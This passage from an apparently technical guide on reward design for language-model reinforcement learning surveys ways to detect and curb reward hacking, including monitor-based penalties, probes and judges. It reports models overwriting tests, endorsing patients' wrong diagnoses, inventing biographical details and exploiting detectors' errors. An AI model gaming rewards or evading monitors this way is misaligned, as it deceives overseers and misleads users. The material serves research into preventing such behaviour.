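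Each scoring function should also give at least one malformed completion a failing score. According to an older Verifiers README from Prime Intellect, the default parser's format reward always returns 1.0, so a real check needs another parser. This mistake is easy to miss during training because the log shows perfect compliance and, as *Goldilocks RL* (2026) proves, a constant reward cancels out of GRPO's advantages. The older interface is now frozen, so designers who move an environment to Prime Intellect's new one should run these tests again.

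Designers can record a property without rewarding it by giving it a weight of zero, which Verifiers supports. For the email task, such properties might include length, the longest passage copied from the email, repetition and the frequency of unusual words, such as "goblin" in OpenAI's models. Designers also need to plot each reward separately, because the total can rise while accuracy falls.

A short trial run on each reward alone can show which one the model is likely to exploit. Li and colleagues trained a model on each reward for 300 steps and measured how far it moved from its starting point, in KL divergence per token. In mathematics, the extra rewards moved it 2.8 to 23 times as far as the correctness reward. By this measure, they identified correctness as the reward to gate on in every setting tested, though they warn that a small movement doesn't prove that a reward matches the goal.

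Another test that takes little compute is to search for high-scoring instructions without changing the model's weights. Biddulph and Carroll (2026) did this in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* with GEPA, a method in which a second language model reads completions and their rewards, then rewrites the system prompt to raise the score. They tried it on three environments with known flaws, one of which rewarded a model for agreeing with the delusions of trusting users but not those of sceptical users.

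When the rewritten prompts led to frequent gaming, they often described the trick in plain words. Models trained with reinforcement learning mentioned it less consistently in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning also needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model calls to converge. The three flaws were simple enough to exploit without reasoning, and most of the searches included explicit instructions to find exploits, so finding none wouldn't show that an environment is safe.

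### Measurements during training

Tests on a fixed set of completions can't cover everything the model will write later. Gupta and Joshi describe a reward model that withstood deliberate attacks, yet a policy still learned to exploit it. A designer should score a sample of new completions at regular intervals with a separate, stronger measure, such as a better judge or a person. Reading 60 completions gives a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of completions.

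Comparison runs show how much of an improvement comes from the reward. One run should use random rewards and another should reward only format, since both kinds of reward have substantially raised some Qwen models' mathematics scores. The experiments should also include more than one model family. In Gupta and Joshi's survey, 44 of the 46 training studies used a Qwen model.

Repeated runs also matter. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment with a yes-or-no judge in which five of ten runs collapsed. If half of all runs collapse, a designer who does only one run has an even chance of missing the problem. With three runs, the chance that none collapses falls to one in eight.

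The designer should choose a stopping rule before training starts, because a rising training reward always seems to justify continuing. One possible rule is to check the stronger measure every 25 steps, stop when three checks in a row fall below its best value, and keep the version that achieved that value. The final test needs different prompts, because choosing the best of many versions on one set of prompts makes that version look better than it is.

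Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol that covers most of these points:

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Its version and settings, and separately the grader for the final tests |
| Errors | Rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training |
| Training | A trusted score beside the training reward, the final and best versions, and the variation between runs |
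| Evaluation | Several model families, random-reward and format-only runs, and benchmarks newer than the model |
| Rewards without labels | How often the rewards are right, as well as how often the labels are |
| Data | Checks of the reference answers, with the checker's verdicts and the code made public |

They also recommend reporting success both on a single attempt and over several attempts, and breaking results down by problem, because an average can hide losses on individual problems.

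### Intervening during training

Designers can also try to detect gaming as it happens and penalise it. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests this on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in three environments. In a programming task, the model could overwrite the tests. In medical chat, it could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis, and in a biography task, it could score higher by adding false details.

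The detectors were either language model judges or probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. In the programming task, the model still gamed the reward in most runs that used simple penalties based on these detectors. Simulated detectors with random errors worked as well or better, even when they were right only 70% or 90% of the time. With the 90% accurate detector, overwriting the tests received an average reward of about 0.8, compared with about 1.25 for an honest attempt. Real detectors make systematic errors, which a model can learn to exploit.

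The strength of the penalty was hard to set. Weak or infrequent penalties didn't stop the gaming. When the penalty was proportional to the detector's score and weighted twice as heavily as correctness, 40% of runs ended up producing only wrong answers. Dropping flagged completions from training instead of penalising them made the probes more reliable but didn't help with judges.

Using easier problems reduced reward gaming even without a detector. The model gamed the reward in all runs on the hard set of programming problems, compared with 60% of runs on the easy set, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often on the easy set.

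The team then applied these lessons to the other two environments. It made the detectors more sensitive, replaced some hard problems with easier ones, and either used a more capable judge or dropped the completions that a probe flagged. Compared with training without a detector, the improved judge reduced gaming by 23.2 percentage points in medical chat and 86.2 points in biographies. The improved probe reduced it by 22.4 points in medical chat but only 9 points in biographies.

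Wong and colleagues tested only one small model, which answered without reasoning first, and they knew in advance what kind of gaming to look for. They also emphasise that no method fully removed gaming without affecting performance.

Retraining the judge is another option. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that researchers retrained to reject phrases it had wrongly accepted. Retraining prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search found other phrases that fooled the retrained judge 8.75% to 31% of the time. Only seven studies in their survey tested defences against exploitable errors during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models.

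A designer who doesn't trust any single reward can optimise against a set of plausible ones. Rubric Dropout does something similar by randomly varying the criteria, while Liu and colleagues, in their work on correlated proxies, train the policy on whichever reward in the set gives it the lowest score. In the email task, the set might contain three weightings of format, length and quality: 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6; 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8; or a third each. The lowest score across the three would be 0.28 for a policy that always wrote filler, 0.84 for one that always invented content, and 0.92 for one that always wrote good summaries. Training on the lowest score would clearly discourage filler but barely distinguish invented content from good summaries, because none of the three rewards measures accuracy.

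Liu and colleagues had no principled way to choose the correlation that defines their set, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen correlation ranged from 0.3 for traffic control to 0.9 for glucose monitoring, and was 0.4 for the language model. On the language model, their policy had a better worst-case result than one trained with an ensemble of reward models, which improved the true reward only slightly.

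A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and finds the weights that would be worst for the policy. A designer can use these weights to see which features a policy could exploit under the proxy reward. The variant lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on features outside the known set.
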